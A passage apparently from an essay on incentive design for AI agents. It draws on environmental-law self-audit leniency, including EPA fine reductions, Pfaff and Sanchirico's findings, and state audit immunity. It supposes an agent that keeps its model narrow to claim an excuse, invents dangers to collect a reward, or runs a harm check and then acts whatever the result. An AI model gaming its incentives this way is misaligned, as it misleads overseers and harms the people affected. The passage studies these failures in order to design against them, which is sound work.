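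Kubyshkina and colleagues allow a full excuse for an agent that never considered a question. This is riskier because it rewards the agent for using a narrow model. Designers could limit the excuse to harms that the agent's developers hadn't thought of either, and add each newly discovered harm to the list of things the agent must consider.

Designers could also reward the agent for finding harm. If it received 10 whenever a check led it to refrain, it would earn 10 whatever the check showed, so it would lose nothing by checking. But it might invent dangers to collect the reward. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms may similarly report moderate violations that don't exist, to distract a regulator from serious ones.

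Environmental law provides some evidence on how such leniency works. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced fines for firms that discover, report and correct their own violations. Under the original terms, a firm could avoid the whole punitive part of a fine if it found the violation through a systematic audit, reported it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. The reduction didn't cover serious harm or repeated violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations firms disclosed with those regulators detected, and questioned the agency's claim that the policy was a success. More than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping.

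Several American states went further. Some kept firms' audit results out of court, and some gave firms immunity from penalties for violations they reported. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that protecting audit results and granting limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, apparently because firms audited themselves more. More sweeping immunity increased pollution, because firms had less reason to prevent it. Similarly, if the agent in the running example could do harm without penalty as long as it had checked first, it would run the check, act whatever the result, and do harm 30% of the time.
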